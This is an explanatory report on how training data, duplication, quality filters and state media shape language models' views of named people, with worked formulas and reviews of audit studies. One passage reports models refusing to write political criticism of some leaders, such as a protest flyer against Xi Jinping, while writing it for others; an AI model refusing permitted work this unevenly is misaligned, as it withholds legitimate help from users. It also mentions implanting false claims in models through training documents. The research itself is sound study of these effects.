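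Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about corrected legal passages. Most answers matched neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% matched the erroneous version, close to what guessing would produce. But when the prompt contained both versions, with dates and a label on the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected one at least 99% of the time.

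These figures do not show that the wrong answers came from the datasets. Gracia tested for a connection by comparing a legal model with the general model it was based on, and the legal model was no more likely to prefer the errors. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool, and a single AI model made most of the classifications.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found a similar problem with prominent retractions. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles, three downloadable models answered "not retracted" in 82% to 88% of cases. They wrongly labelled an article as retracted only 28 times with 34,070 other articles. Very few articles are ever retracted, so "not retracted" is a safe guess for a model that has retained no information about what happened to one.

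These studies concern laws and research papers, but Marl's acquittal resembles a retraction. It comes later, in a separate document, and changes how a reader should understand the arrest report without changing the report's text. Developers could check a public database for retracted papers, but a caretaker's acquittal may be recorded only in a court file and 50 words in a local paper.

### Copies and filters

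The software that removes duplicates from training text compares wording, not authorship. If one critic writes nine columns about Pell in different words, all nine will probably remain.

Where exact copies do survive, repetition can compensate for a lack of variety. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant and found that, for plausible claims, they could use far fewer documents without weakening the effect if they repeated each one more often. Greater variety made little difference to answers to direct questions, but it made the model more likely to apply the claim in related tasks. Repeated reports of Marl's arrest might therefore be enough to affect an answer about who he is, and differently worded reports might also affect advice about whether to hire him. However, even the smaller collections were much more varied than eight copies of one article. Schuster, Gautam and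 Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition among retrieved documents can also reverse a preference for institutional sources.

Quality filters also influence which accounts a model encounters. These programs discard web pages that differ too much from text the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from randomly selected web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

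The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Each difference was small. For example, where local home values were twice as high, a newspaper's average score was one percentage point higher. Subject and style made more difference in a sample of opinion pieces. Those about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces twice as long scored nine points higher. Pieces that used words such as "I" or "you" scored five points lower.

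A long, impersonal attack on a politician would therefore tend to score higher than a short letter from someone who had worked with her. The letter's accuracy would not make up the difference, because the filter gave similar scores to news outlets that fact-checkers considered reliable and unreliable. In a public imitation of OpenAI's collection of pages popular on Reddit, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian supplied the most. Such a collection might include a national newspaper's only article about an official but omit years of local coverage.

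Developers have since adopted other filters, which may keep different kinds of pages. A fact on a discarded page also stays in the training data if it appears on pages the filter keeps. Pan and colleagues took their questions from pages of the kind that filters discard, and the best models could still give at least one correct answer to nearly all of them. But the facts about Pell may appear only on discarded pages.

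### A worked illustration

Copying and filtering both change the mix of documents, and a simple weighted average shows why the mix matters. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, and it takes for granted that slanted text shifts a model's stance, which only experiments can establish. Let

stance = (k × prior + sum of document slants) / (k + number of documents).

The prior counts as much as k documents. Suppose that k = 10 and the prior is mildly favourable, at +0.2. A critic has written nine documents about Pell, each with a slant of −0.8, and other people have written three, each at +0.4. The result is

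(10 × 0.2 − 9 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / (10 + 12) = −4.0 / 22 ≈ −0.18.

If the critic counted only once, it would be

(10 × 0.2 − 0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / (10 + 4) = 2.4 / 14 ≈ +0.17.

The stance changes from unfavourable to favourable although nobody has changed their opinion of Pell. A filter that removed two of the three favourable documents and kept all nine of the critic's would move the stance the other way, to −0.24.

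With no documents, the model's stance equals its prior. With 1,200 documents in the original mix, it falls to −0.49, close to the documents' average slant of −0.5. Adding documents doesn't dilute the critic's influence, because the critic also wrote three quarters of the added ones. The table compares this with a mix in which the critic wrote only a quarter.

| Documents | Critic wrote three quarters | Critic wrote one quarter |
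|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 12 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| 1,200 | −0.49 | +0.10 |

The formula also gives D, the difference in stance between a favourable and an unfavourable dominant source. Let n be the number of documents, p the dominant source's share of them and g the gap between its favourable and unfavourable slants. Everything else cancels out, leaving

D = p × g × n / (k + n).

If the source's slant could be either +0.8 or −0.8, g is 1.6. The four officials from the first section would then have these values:

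| Official | Documents | Largest source's share | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coroner | 4 | 25% | 0.11 |
| Tax assessor | 4 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Harbour master | 40 | 95% | 1.22 |
| School inspector | 40 | 12.5% | 0.16 |

Concentration of authorship therefore matters separately from scarcity. The tax assessor and the coroner have equally little coverage, but slant affects the assessor four times as much. It also affects the assessor more than the school inspector, who has ten times as many documents. In this formula, scarcity alone reduces the effect of slant because it leaves more weight on the prior.

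For a model's memory of its pretraining text, k = 10 is probably much too low. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to make a model adopt a false claim, though many of those claims had to replace something the model already knew. With k = 1,000, the harbour master's D would fall to 0.06 and the tax assessor's to less than 0.01. The assessor's D would still be four times the coroner's, because they have the same number of documents and k affects them equally.

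Averaging may also be the wrong assumption. In the factual tests, models often gave one account and left out the other instead of combining them. If a model adopted the most common account of Pell, its stance would match the critic's, −0.8, even if the critic had written only seven of the 12 documents.

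## How models' views of named people are measured, and what the measurements show

The formulas in the last two sections treat a model's stance as a number between −1 and +1, but a model produces text, so researchers have to work out the number from that. Some ask a model to describe a person and then use a model to rate the description. Others put different names into the same sentence and check whether a model's interpretation of it changes.

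### Describing a person, then rating the description

The simplest method is to ask a model for its opinion of a person, but models often refuse to give one. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models to compare the candidates on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. OpenAI's GPT models refused most often, Google's Gemini models least often, and Anthropic's Claude models were in between. The answers therefore came disproportionately from some developers' models.

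Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, measured models' views without asking for their opinions directly. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). A typical first prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, with five options from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Snowden's leaks, his stay in Russia and the divided public opinion of him, and rated the description neutral.

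The researchers chose this procedure after testing variations of it on 200 people. Models often refused when the researchers also asked for a moral evaluation. Presenting the description as somebody else's work made refusals much less common.

To compare groups of people, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 label each person based on their English Wikipedia summary, for example as a supporter or opponent of the European Union. They found that the language of the prompt affected the ratings. Ratings in Chinese were relatively favourable to supporters of China and very unfavourable to its critics. Ratings in Russian reflected a more critical view of the West, and those in Arabic favoured advocates of free markets. Ratings in English, French and Spanish were similar to one another and relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmental protection.

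Ratings also varied with the developer's region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with minority groups and human rights, and models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. The sharpest contrast was between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive social values than xAI's Grok, which was relatively favourable to advocates of national sovereignty.

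*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) complicates the regional finding, because it found no statistically significant tendency for models to favour leaders from their developers' own countries. Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, showed no special favour towards Chinese leaders. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, since the contrast Buyl and colleagues found between American and Chinese models involves a change of language as well as developer, and many of the people in it were activists.

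One weakness of describing and then rating is that each model rated only its own descriptions. Claude and Grok could write equally admiring biographies but get different scores because Grok rates its own "positive" and Claude rates its own "neutral". Having every model rate every description would show whether a difference came from the writing or the rating.

The models may also use the scale differently in different languages. Average ratings were highest in Arabic and Chinese and lowest in Russian. Subtracting each language's average would not fix this, because the scale has a maximum. Every model rated the British humanitarian Nicholas Winton "very positive" in every language, so lowering all the Chinese scores would create a disagreement about him that might not exist. Buyl and colleagues therefore focused on the largest differences between models and on averages over groups of people.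 Their scores are less suitable for judging whether a model treats a particular person fairly.

### Scoring open commentary

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested models' views of 290 American politicians, Supreme Court justices and journalists, along with political leaders of other Western countries. For each person, Rozado drew 15 prompts at random from a list of neutral ones, such as "Tell me the most important facts to know about" followed by the name. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every model's answers as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) towards the person. The person's score was the average of the 15 labels, so six positive answers, eight neutral and one negative would give (6 − 1)/15, or about +0.33.

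Most of the 20 chat models wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. Six base models, which had not been through post-training, showed a much milder tilt in the same direction. Rozado also included two models he had trained himself, one on left-wing text and one on right-wing text. Their answers tilted as expected, which shows that the method can detect a political slant.

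If a person's labels have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 15 labels has a standard error of 0.6/√15, or about 0.15. A difference of 0.2 between two journalists' averages could then easily be due to chance. Averages over hundreds of people can be informative even when each person's score is this imprecise.

A single label also combines the facts in an answer with its wording. An answer that neutrally reports a criminal conviction might receive −1, and so might one that describes a person with no convictions in contemptuous terms. If an answer about Dora Pell, the invented water commissioner, received −1, somebody would have to compare it with the facts to learn whether it contained a false accusation, left out the money she saved on the pipe project or described her in hostile words.

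### Changing only the name

Another approach is to state the facts in a sentence and change only the name. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 sentences from European news coverage, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict," and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each. The prompt began "Analyze the sentiment towards the target of the following sentence", and the model had to answer "negative", "neutral" or "positive". The right answer depends only on the sentence, so it should be the same for every name.

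The researchers rejected sentences that would make sense for only one person, such as a report of Angela Merkel's coalition talks with another German party. They ran the test on seven models in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million answers. They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when every name receives the same label and 1 bit when half the names receive "positive" and half "neutral". No combination of model and language was perfectly consistent.

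Models labelled the same sentence more positively when it named a left-wing or centrist politician than when it named a right-wing or far-right one. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and larger in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen than in the small ones. The average score was −0.81 for Adolf Hitler and +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime.

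The prompt may have affected some individual scores. It included nine correctly labeled example sentences, several of which named real politicians. Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, was the target of one negative example, and her score of −0.28 was among the lowest.

Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country, and the political bias largely disappeared. The scores they list for fictional names run from −0.057 to +0.036, a much narrower range than for real politicians. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's (+0.03 against −0.01), and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. The models may have associated some fictional names with real people. "Vladimir" appeared repeatedly among the lowest scores, and one of the two lowest-scoring names, János Sárközi, resembles that of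 former French president Nicolas Sarkozy.

The fictional names are also the closest these studies come to people with no coverage, for whom a model has only its prior. The prior had a small effect in this test. The experiment compares people with a lot of coverage to people with none, so it leaves out people whom a model may know from a few articles.

### A larger audit and its bias score

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) extended the method to 16 models and about 1.9 billion data points. The audit covered 984 politicians, along with countries and companies, in English, Russian and Chinese. For politicians, it tested sentiment, leadership, policy intent and ethical misconduct. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task.

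One sentence about misconduct described a politician with undisclosed ties to firms that a policy affected. The possible labels were "minor lapse" (worth 3), "conflict of interest" (2) and "requires investigation" (1). The audit used the probability that the model assigned to each label, so

score = 3 × P(minor lapse) + 2 × P(conflict of interest) + 1 × P(requires investigation).

It then compared each name with all the others in the same sentence:

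normalised score = (score − average for all names) / (standard deviation for all names).

Here is how this would work for three invented politicians.

| Politician | Minor lapse | Conflict of interest | Requires investigation | Score | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | +1.22 |
| Brandt | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Costa | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −1.22 |

The average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.163. All three politicians would receive the correct label, "conflict of interest", but the score shows that the model leans towards being lenient with Adler and harsh with Costa. The audit averages these results over all the sentences in a task and then over tasks. If Adler scored −0.62 on a second sentence, the average for the two would be +0.30.

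Because of the division by the standard deviation, the normalised values would be exactly the same as in the table if the three scores were 2.002, 2.000 and 1.998. A high average therefore shows that a name consistently ranks above others, but not that the name makes much difference to the scores. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest average among politicians, at +0.55, and Donald Trump had the lowest, at −0.87.

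The effect on accuracy was usually small. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had a bias score of +0.50, but the models' accuracy for sentences with his name was only 0.03 below average on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing names with "X" did not significantly change accuracy overall. The models associate attitudes with politicians' names, but the text of a clear sentence usually outweighs those attitudes.

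GPT-5.1's sentences might not have resembled real news writing, so Elbouanani and colleagues also ran the test on real texts, including news sentences and social media posts. They masked the original names and rewrote some passages to remove identifying details. For politicians in news sentences, the correlation between bias scores from real and artificial text ranged from 0.70 to 0.98, depending on the model and language. Politicians who scored badly in the artificial sentences usually scored badly in the real ones too. This supports using artificial sentences for classification, but it does not test what a model would write in a biography.

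Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, while right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052. Women scored higher than men (+0.075 against −0.019). Far-right politicians scored well below the others when models judged whether a policy served the public, but slightly above them on leadership.

Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones (average magnitude 0.105 against 0.076). Instruction-tuned models, which have had a form of post-training, had weaker biases than base models (0.346 against 0.432) in the same direction, but the effect was negligible by the researchers' own standard for effect sizes. The audit rescaled the scores separately for each model, so these magnitudes mostly reflect how consistently names kept their rank from one sentence to the next. The finding on model size is more secure because the 2025 study found the same pattern without dividing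 by the standard deviation.

Name swapping can't detect which facts a model would include in a description, since the researchers supply all the facts. This may help to explain an apparent conflict between two findings about language. The audit found that China and Russia scored lower when the prompts were in their own languages, whereas Buyl and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese and Russian produced ratings more in line with those countries' views. A model describing a politician can mention different achievements and scandals in Chinese than in English, which isn't possible when it only labels a ready-made sentence. The two studies also rated different things, countries in the audit's finding and people in Buyl and colleagues'.

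A name-swapping test could therefore miss the most likely problem in Dora Pell's case. A model might label a sentence about her expense reports fairly, yet mention only those reports when a user asks who she is.

### From a measured stance to its cause

An unfavourable score does not show that a model learned from slanted sources. At least four things can contribute to it, and for simplicity we can suppose that they add up:

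measured stance = deserved reputation + slant of sources + effect of post-training + judge's bias.

A researcher could isolate one term by changing it and keeping the others the same. The existing studies do this only in part.

Reputation explains some of the extreme scores, such as Hitler's −0.81, since even a fair account of his life would be damning. If the model lets that reputation change how it reads an unrelated sentence, it is misusing the information, which need not be skewed. As in Rozado's earlier study of Wikipedia, a gap between the scores of left-wing and right-wing politicians may partly reflect what the politicians did.

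The people's conduct can't explain the language differences that Buyl and colleagues found, just as it can't explain those between the English and Spanish Wikipedia biographies. The texts available in each language might explain them, but so might differences in post-training or in how the models use the rating scale. The researchers did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Differences between two developers' models in the same language could also come from the training text or the post-training, among other causes, since developers choose both.

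A researcher can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its tuned version. Rozado found a stronger political tilt in chat models than in base models, while the 2026 audit found slightly weaker biases after instruction tuning. Rozado warns that base models often produce incoherent text, which can make a tilt harder to measure. The audit avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of fixed labels, but it averaged over countries and companies as well as politicians, and its rescaled scores don't show the absolute size of the effect. Both studies found the same political direction in base models, which suggests that post-training was not its only source.

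Some of the gap that Rozado measured could also come from bias in the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored all the texts. In a 2025 test by Elbouanani and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini labelled otherwise identical sentences more positively when they named politicians from socially liberal, economically left-wing parties. But a bias that is the same for every text about a person can't explain why chat models scored differently from base models, because it cancels out, as in the comparison of Wikipedia with Grokipedia.

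A model used as a judge can misread a sentence even if it is politically neutral. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) reports that models from late 2023 onwards agreed closely with human coders about sentiment, but that weaker ones often confused who had done what to whom. For example, they might read a sentence about a ruling party that "suffocates" opposition-governed cities as saying that the opposition was doing the suffocating. Leading open models had largely overcome this by 2026. A model that made the same mistake with a local report about an auditor who criticised Pell would record Pell as criticising the auditor.

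A judge's assigned political persona can also affect its accuracy. In a small test with 30 topics, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models usually labelled sentiment less accurately when told to adopt a strongly ideological persona. Adding a second judge can help. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rate how democratic countries were. For the countries that human experts found hardest to rate, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other almost always too optimistic, but their combined ratings were much closer to the experts'. Combining judges works only when their errors differ, because two judges with the same bias would agree.

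Another precaution is to hide names from the judge, as the study of parliamentary speeches did. This works poorly for a famous senator, whom a judge could identify from almost any biography. It should work better for Pell, because a judge that has never learned about her has no prior view of her to affect the rating. Her occupation could still influence the rating, so a researcher would have to decide whether to hide that too.

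None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the sources' slant. Rozado says the political tilt may come from Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing, but concedes that they probably make up only a small part of most training text. He argues that their share of the political text would be more relevant. For an individual, the relevant share is the dominant source's share of the text about that person. To measure the effect of that source's slant, researchers would have to change its articles and keep everything else the same.

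### Who is missing from the samples

Buyl and colleagues required everyone in their sample to have a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. For most occupations, they also required a minimum popularity score,

popularity = ln(L) + ln(v) − ln(CV),

where L is the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and CV measures how unevenly those views were spread over time. Politicians needed a score of 13 and journalists needed 15. With articles in only the six required languages and a CV of 1, a politician would need about 74,000 page views and a journalist about 545,000. Social activists, political scientists and diplomats had no minimum score, but they still needed the six summaries.

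The researchers then discarded 14.26% of answers because the model had refused or its description did not match the Wikipedia summary. Baichuan, a Chinese model, described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for his work with dogs, apparently confusing him with Ivan Pavlov. The researchers also dropped people from the results for a language, as possibly "too obscure", if fewer than half of the models had a valid answer about them in that language. These filters made the political comparisons more reliable, but they also removed invented biographies and confusion with namesakes, which are among the main risks for people with little coverage.

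Both studies by Elbouanani and colleagues selected politicians mentioned often in a large collection of news articles. The 2025 study did this deliberately, because tests with fictional names had shown that political bias arises mainly for people a model has often encountered. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wikipedia popularity closely tracks how often a name appears in pretraining text, so studies that sample popular people also select people who appear often in that text.

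Newer work has covered more countries, but still not obscure people. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models supported or opposed 4,600 social media posts by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries. A model can oppose a post without disparaging the politician who wrote it.

Neither Buyl and colleagues nor the 2026 audit reports how stance varies with popularity. The closest result is in the audit's analysis of which politicians the models treated alike. The most similar pairs usually shared a first name, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar or Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Zalek. These pairs were often more alike than politicians from the same party. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the first name when it has learned little about the individual. If this happens with politicians who are often in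 the news, it probably happens more with people who rarely are.

Name swapping is harder to interpret because models represent some names better than others. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* found that this can happen even when the names have similar social associations, and that it can affect the model's later output. Replacing one obscure name with another might therefore change a label even if the model knows nothing about either person.

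Studies of other questions show that results can be broken down by popularity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested factual knowledge of 600 subjects in three popularity groups. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about the least popular group and 47% of those about the most popular, but its statements about the most popular group were slightly less accurate. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the number of Google results to control for authors' fame, and found that models identified who wrote a text more accurately when the author was better known. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) examined how often models chose particular Mainland Chinese and Taiwanese names, and found that the names' popularity did not explain the regional bias. None of these studies measured whether models described people favourably.

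Buyl and colleagues have a popularity score for each person, and Elbouanani and colleagues have counts of news mentions, so either team could check whether stance changes with fame within its sample. Extending the comparison to someone like Pell would take more work, because Buyl and colleagues used Wikipedia to check that a model had described the right person, and she has no article there. Researchers would have to establish the facts of her life from local records before they could tell an unfavourable description from a false one.

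## Experiments on whether slanted text changes a model's judgement

Researchers can test whether slanted text changes a model's stance by training a model on such text and comparing its answers with those of the same model without the extra training. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with Chinese state media in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026). The paper also describes five other studies that follow the same kind of text from the web into commercial models.

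The dominant source in these studies is a government and the people covered are national leaders, so the studies are a distant comparison for Dora Pell, the invented water commissioner. But in one of the six, the researchers controlled the text the model learned from, which nobody can do when testing a finished commercial model.

### State media in the training text

Some articles in Chinese newspapers follow scripts written by the government. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, Waight and colleagues worked with 530,694 of these articles and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. In the first study, they searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text with 189.5 million documents in Chinese.

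The search compared sequences of five consecutive words. If no sequence appears twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

shared sequences / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second).

According to the project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any state article. Two articles with 500 sequences each would have to share 100 sequences to match. A web page with 2,500 sequences would just reach the threshold if it reprinted an entire state article of 100 sequences, since 100/√(2,500 × 100) is 0.2. The search could therefore find partial copies as well as full reprints.

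About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues found matches in 3.28% to 23.98% of documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, depending on the name or term. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A developer who blocked those websites would still train on most of the state's wording.

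Even 24% is far below the figure in the harbour master's case, where 95% of the coverage came from one reporter. But the search detects only copied wording, and a government that censors the press also affects what everyone else publishes, so the remaining 76% may contain less criticism than it would in a freer country.

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so in the second study the researchers tested whether models had memorised state media. They chose 20-word phrases distinctive of state media, gave models the first half of each and checked the continuation. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI nearly reproduced the second half for 3% to 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

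On the project page *Memorization Evidence*, a continuation counts as nearly matching the original if the edit distance between them is below 0.4, or fewer than about four changes per ten characters, which allows a lot of variation. Official slogans may also be easier to predict than ordinary prose. The results are good evidence that the models were trained on such wording, but a model can complete a slogan without answering questions about the government favourably.

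### Adding slanted text to a model

In the third study, the experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on one of three collections of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general web pages from CulturaX. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they chose this model because it had trained on little or no Chinese state media. The researchers then asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable than that of a baseline Llama 2, which had been trained to follow instructions but not on the added documents.

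After being retrained on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. After 64,000 articles, the change was obvious in individual answers. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model called it "an autocratic country", while the retrained model answered that China is democratic and used the Party's term "people's democracy".

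The 80% shows how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much. Suppose the difference between the two models' answers follows a normal distribution with average d and standard deviation s. The retrained model then gives the more favourable answer with probability

Φ(d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result of 80% means that d is about 0.84 × s. On the scale from −1 to +1, d would be 0.08 if s were 0.1, and 0.42 if s were 0.5. The same 80% could come from a slight but consistent change in tone or from a large and erratic one.

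*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three collections made the model more favourable to China, including the general web pages used as a control. Perhaps those pages also contained state wording, or perhaps they contained little criticism. Whatever the reason, part of the headline figure of 80% came from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then web pages, so the content of the documents also mattered. The two kinds of state news probably differed in which events they covered as well as in their language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of which events were covered.

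The added documents were also the last training text before the model was tuned to follow instructions. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. In ordinary pretraining, the same 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of others, and later text could overwrite much of their effect.

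Some of the change carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese. These languages share many characters with simplified Chinese, so a model breaks their text into some of the same pieces. A name spelled the same way in two languages can create a similar overlap, so unfavourable Italian articles about someone might affect a model's answers in English, although the experiment didn't test names.

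### The same question in Chinese and English

Researchers can't retrain commercial models like GPT-4o or Claude with and without state media, so in the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked such models the same questions in Chinese and in English. If Chinese state media has influenced a model, the effect should be strongest in its Chinese answers, because most of that text is in Chinese.

The study used 828 prompts, built from 18 templates and covering six countries. Of these, 504 were about institutions, 234 about leaders and 90 about countries. One template asked whether a named person was a good leader, using ten names that included Mao Zedong and Donald Trump. Nine human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each answer came from, and chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time.

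According to the summary *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, the raters chose the Chinese-language answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for prompts about other countries. If models simply wrote more warmly in Chinese, the same gap should have appeared for every country.

The researchers also used models as judges. The table shows how often the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions.

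| Model | Chinese-language answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the two GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the two Claude models, so two of these models judged their own answers. The human ratings are a useful check, but they covered only GPT-3.5.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones from conversations with ChatGPT and from Chinese question-and-answer websites. This matters because people rarely ask a chatbot questions such as whether a country's central bank is democratic. For 822 political questions from ChatGPT users, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's government nearly 75% of the time with Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% with GPT-4o.

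These comparisons keep the model and the question the same, but post-training may differ between languages, as it may in Buyl and colleagues' results. A model might also adjust its answer to what it predicts a Chinese-speaking user wants to read. The Llama experiment makes training text a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in commercial models comes from training text.

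Models can treat leaders differently because of what they have learned about speech laws. Osmonbekov describes tests in which Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those concerning freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five for one against Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Refusing for this reason protects a leader's image even if the model has read no praise of that leader.

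### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Spanish would not qualify Spain, because most Spanish text comes from other countries, where the Spanish government has no control over it. They compared answers to 6,051 prompts with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking of how freely journalists can work.

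Models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language than in English when the country had less press freedom. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable than its English one 75% of the time for countries with the worst press freedom, compared with 54% for those with the best.

Waight and colleagues stress that this result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from other countries in wealth, in how much people publish online and in how well models handle their languages. A model that handles a language poorly might give blander answers in it, and a bland answer about a repressive government looks favourable beside a critical one in English. The China studies strengthen the case that media control explains the result, but they can't rule out these other causes outside China.

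### Newer models

The models in the original audits were obsolete by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. All nine models in *Model Audit*, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when the question was in Chinese. A panel of six models judged the responses, which reduces the problem of models scoring themselves. The relationship with press freedom in *Cross-National Audit* also persisted.

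In the original studies, the judge compared refusals with other answers, and a refusal usually lost to a substantive answer. A model that refused a question in English but answered it in Chinese would therefore add to the measured gap, even if the Chinese answer was neutral. The new tests exclude any question that a model refused in either language. This is fairer, but it removes more than a fifth of the questions for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

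DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a small gap between languages can mislead. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, apparently because its English answers were already very favourable. To compare models, *Cross-Model Audit* matched them in the same language and estimated each one's odds of giving the more favourable answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times the average model's, so it would give the more favourable answer in roughly 40 of every 41 comparisons with an average model. Its developer's choices might explain this better than Chinese web text, because other developers' models were presumably trained on much of the same text. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, likewise found that a model's origin was the better predictor of variation in bias on American governance and foreign policy.

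Newer models also completed more of the state media phrases than older ones. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. The replications on 2026 models repeat only the audits, so the evidence that adding text changes a model's answers still comes from retraining Llama 2 and, in a further check, Llama 3.1.

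### From a government to a water commissioner

Chinese state media seems to have been influential because there was enough of it, its phrasing was consistent, and it appeared in a language with relatively little text from other sources. These three conditions apply unevenly to a person with little coverage.

The clearest difference is volume. Four documents cover the tax assessor, while Llama was retrained on at least 6,400 that praised or defended the same government. Those articles could reinforce one another even when they concerned different officials, because a favourable report on one ministry also supports a favourable view of the state. A reporter's view of the tax assessor has no comparable support. The reporter accounts for a larger share of the coverage than the Chinese state does, but four documents may be too few to have a detectable effect on a model's weights.

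Consistent phrasing carries over better. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same wording moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the general information environment. A local paper can spread wording this way on a small scale. If it always calls Pell "the embattled water commissioner", other outlets may adopt the phrase in articles that are otherwise their own. Software that removes duplicate documents would probably keep those articles, and a model would be trained on the same judgement in each.

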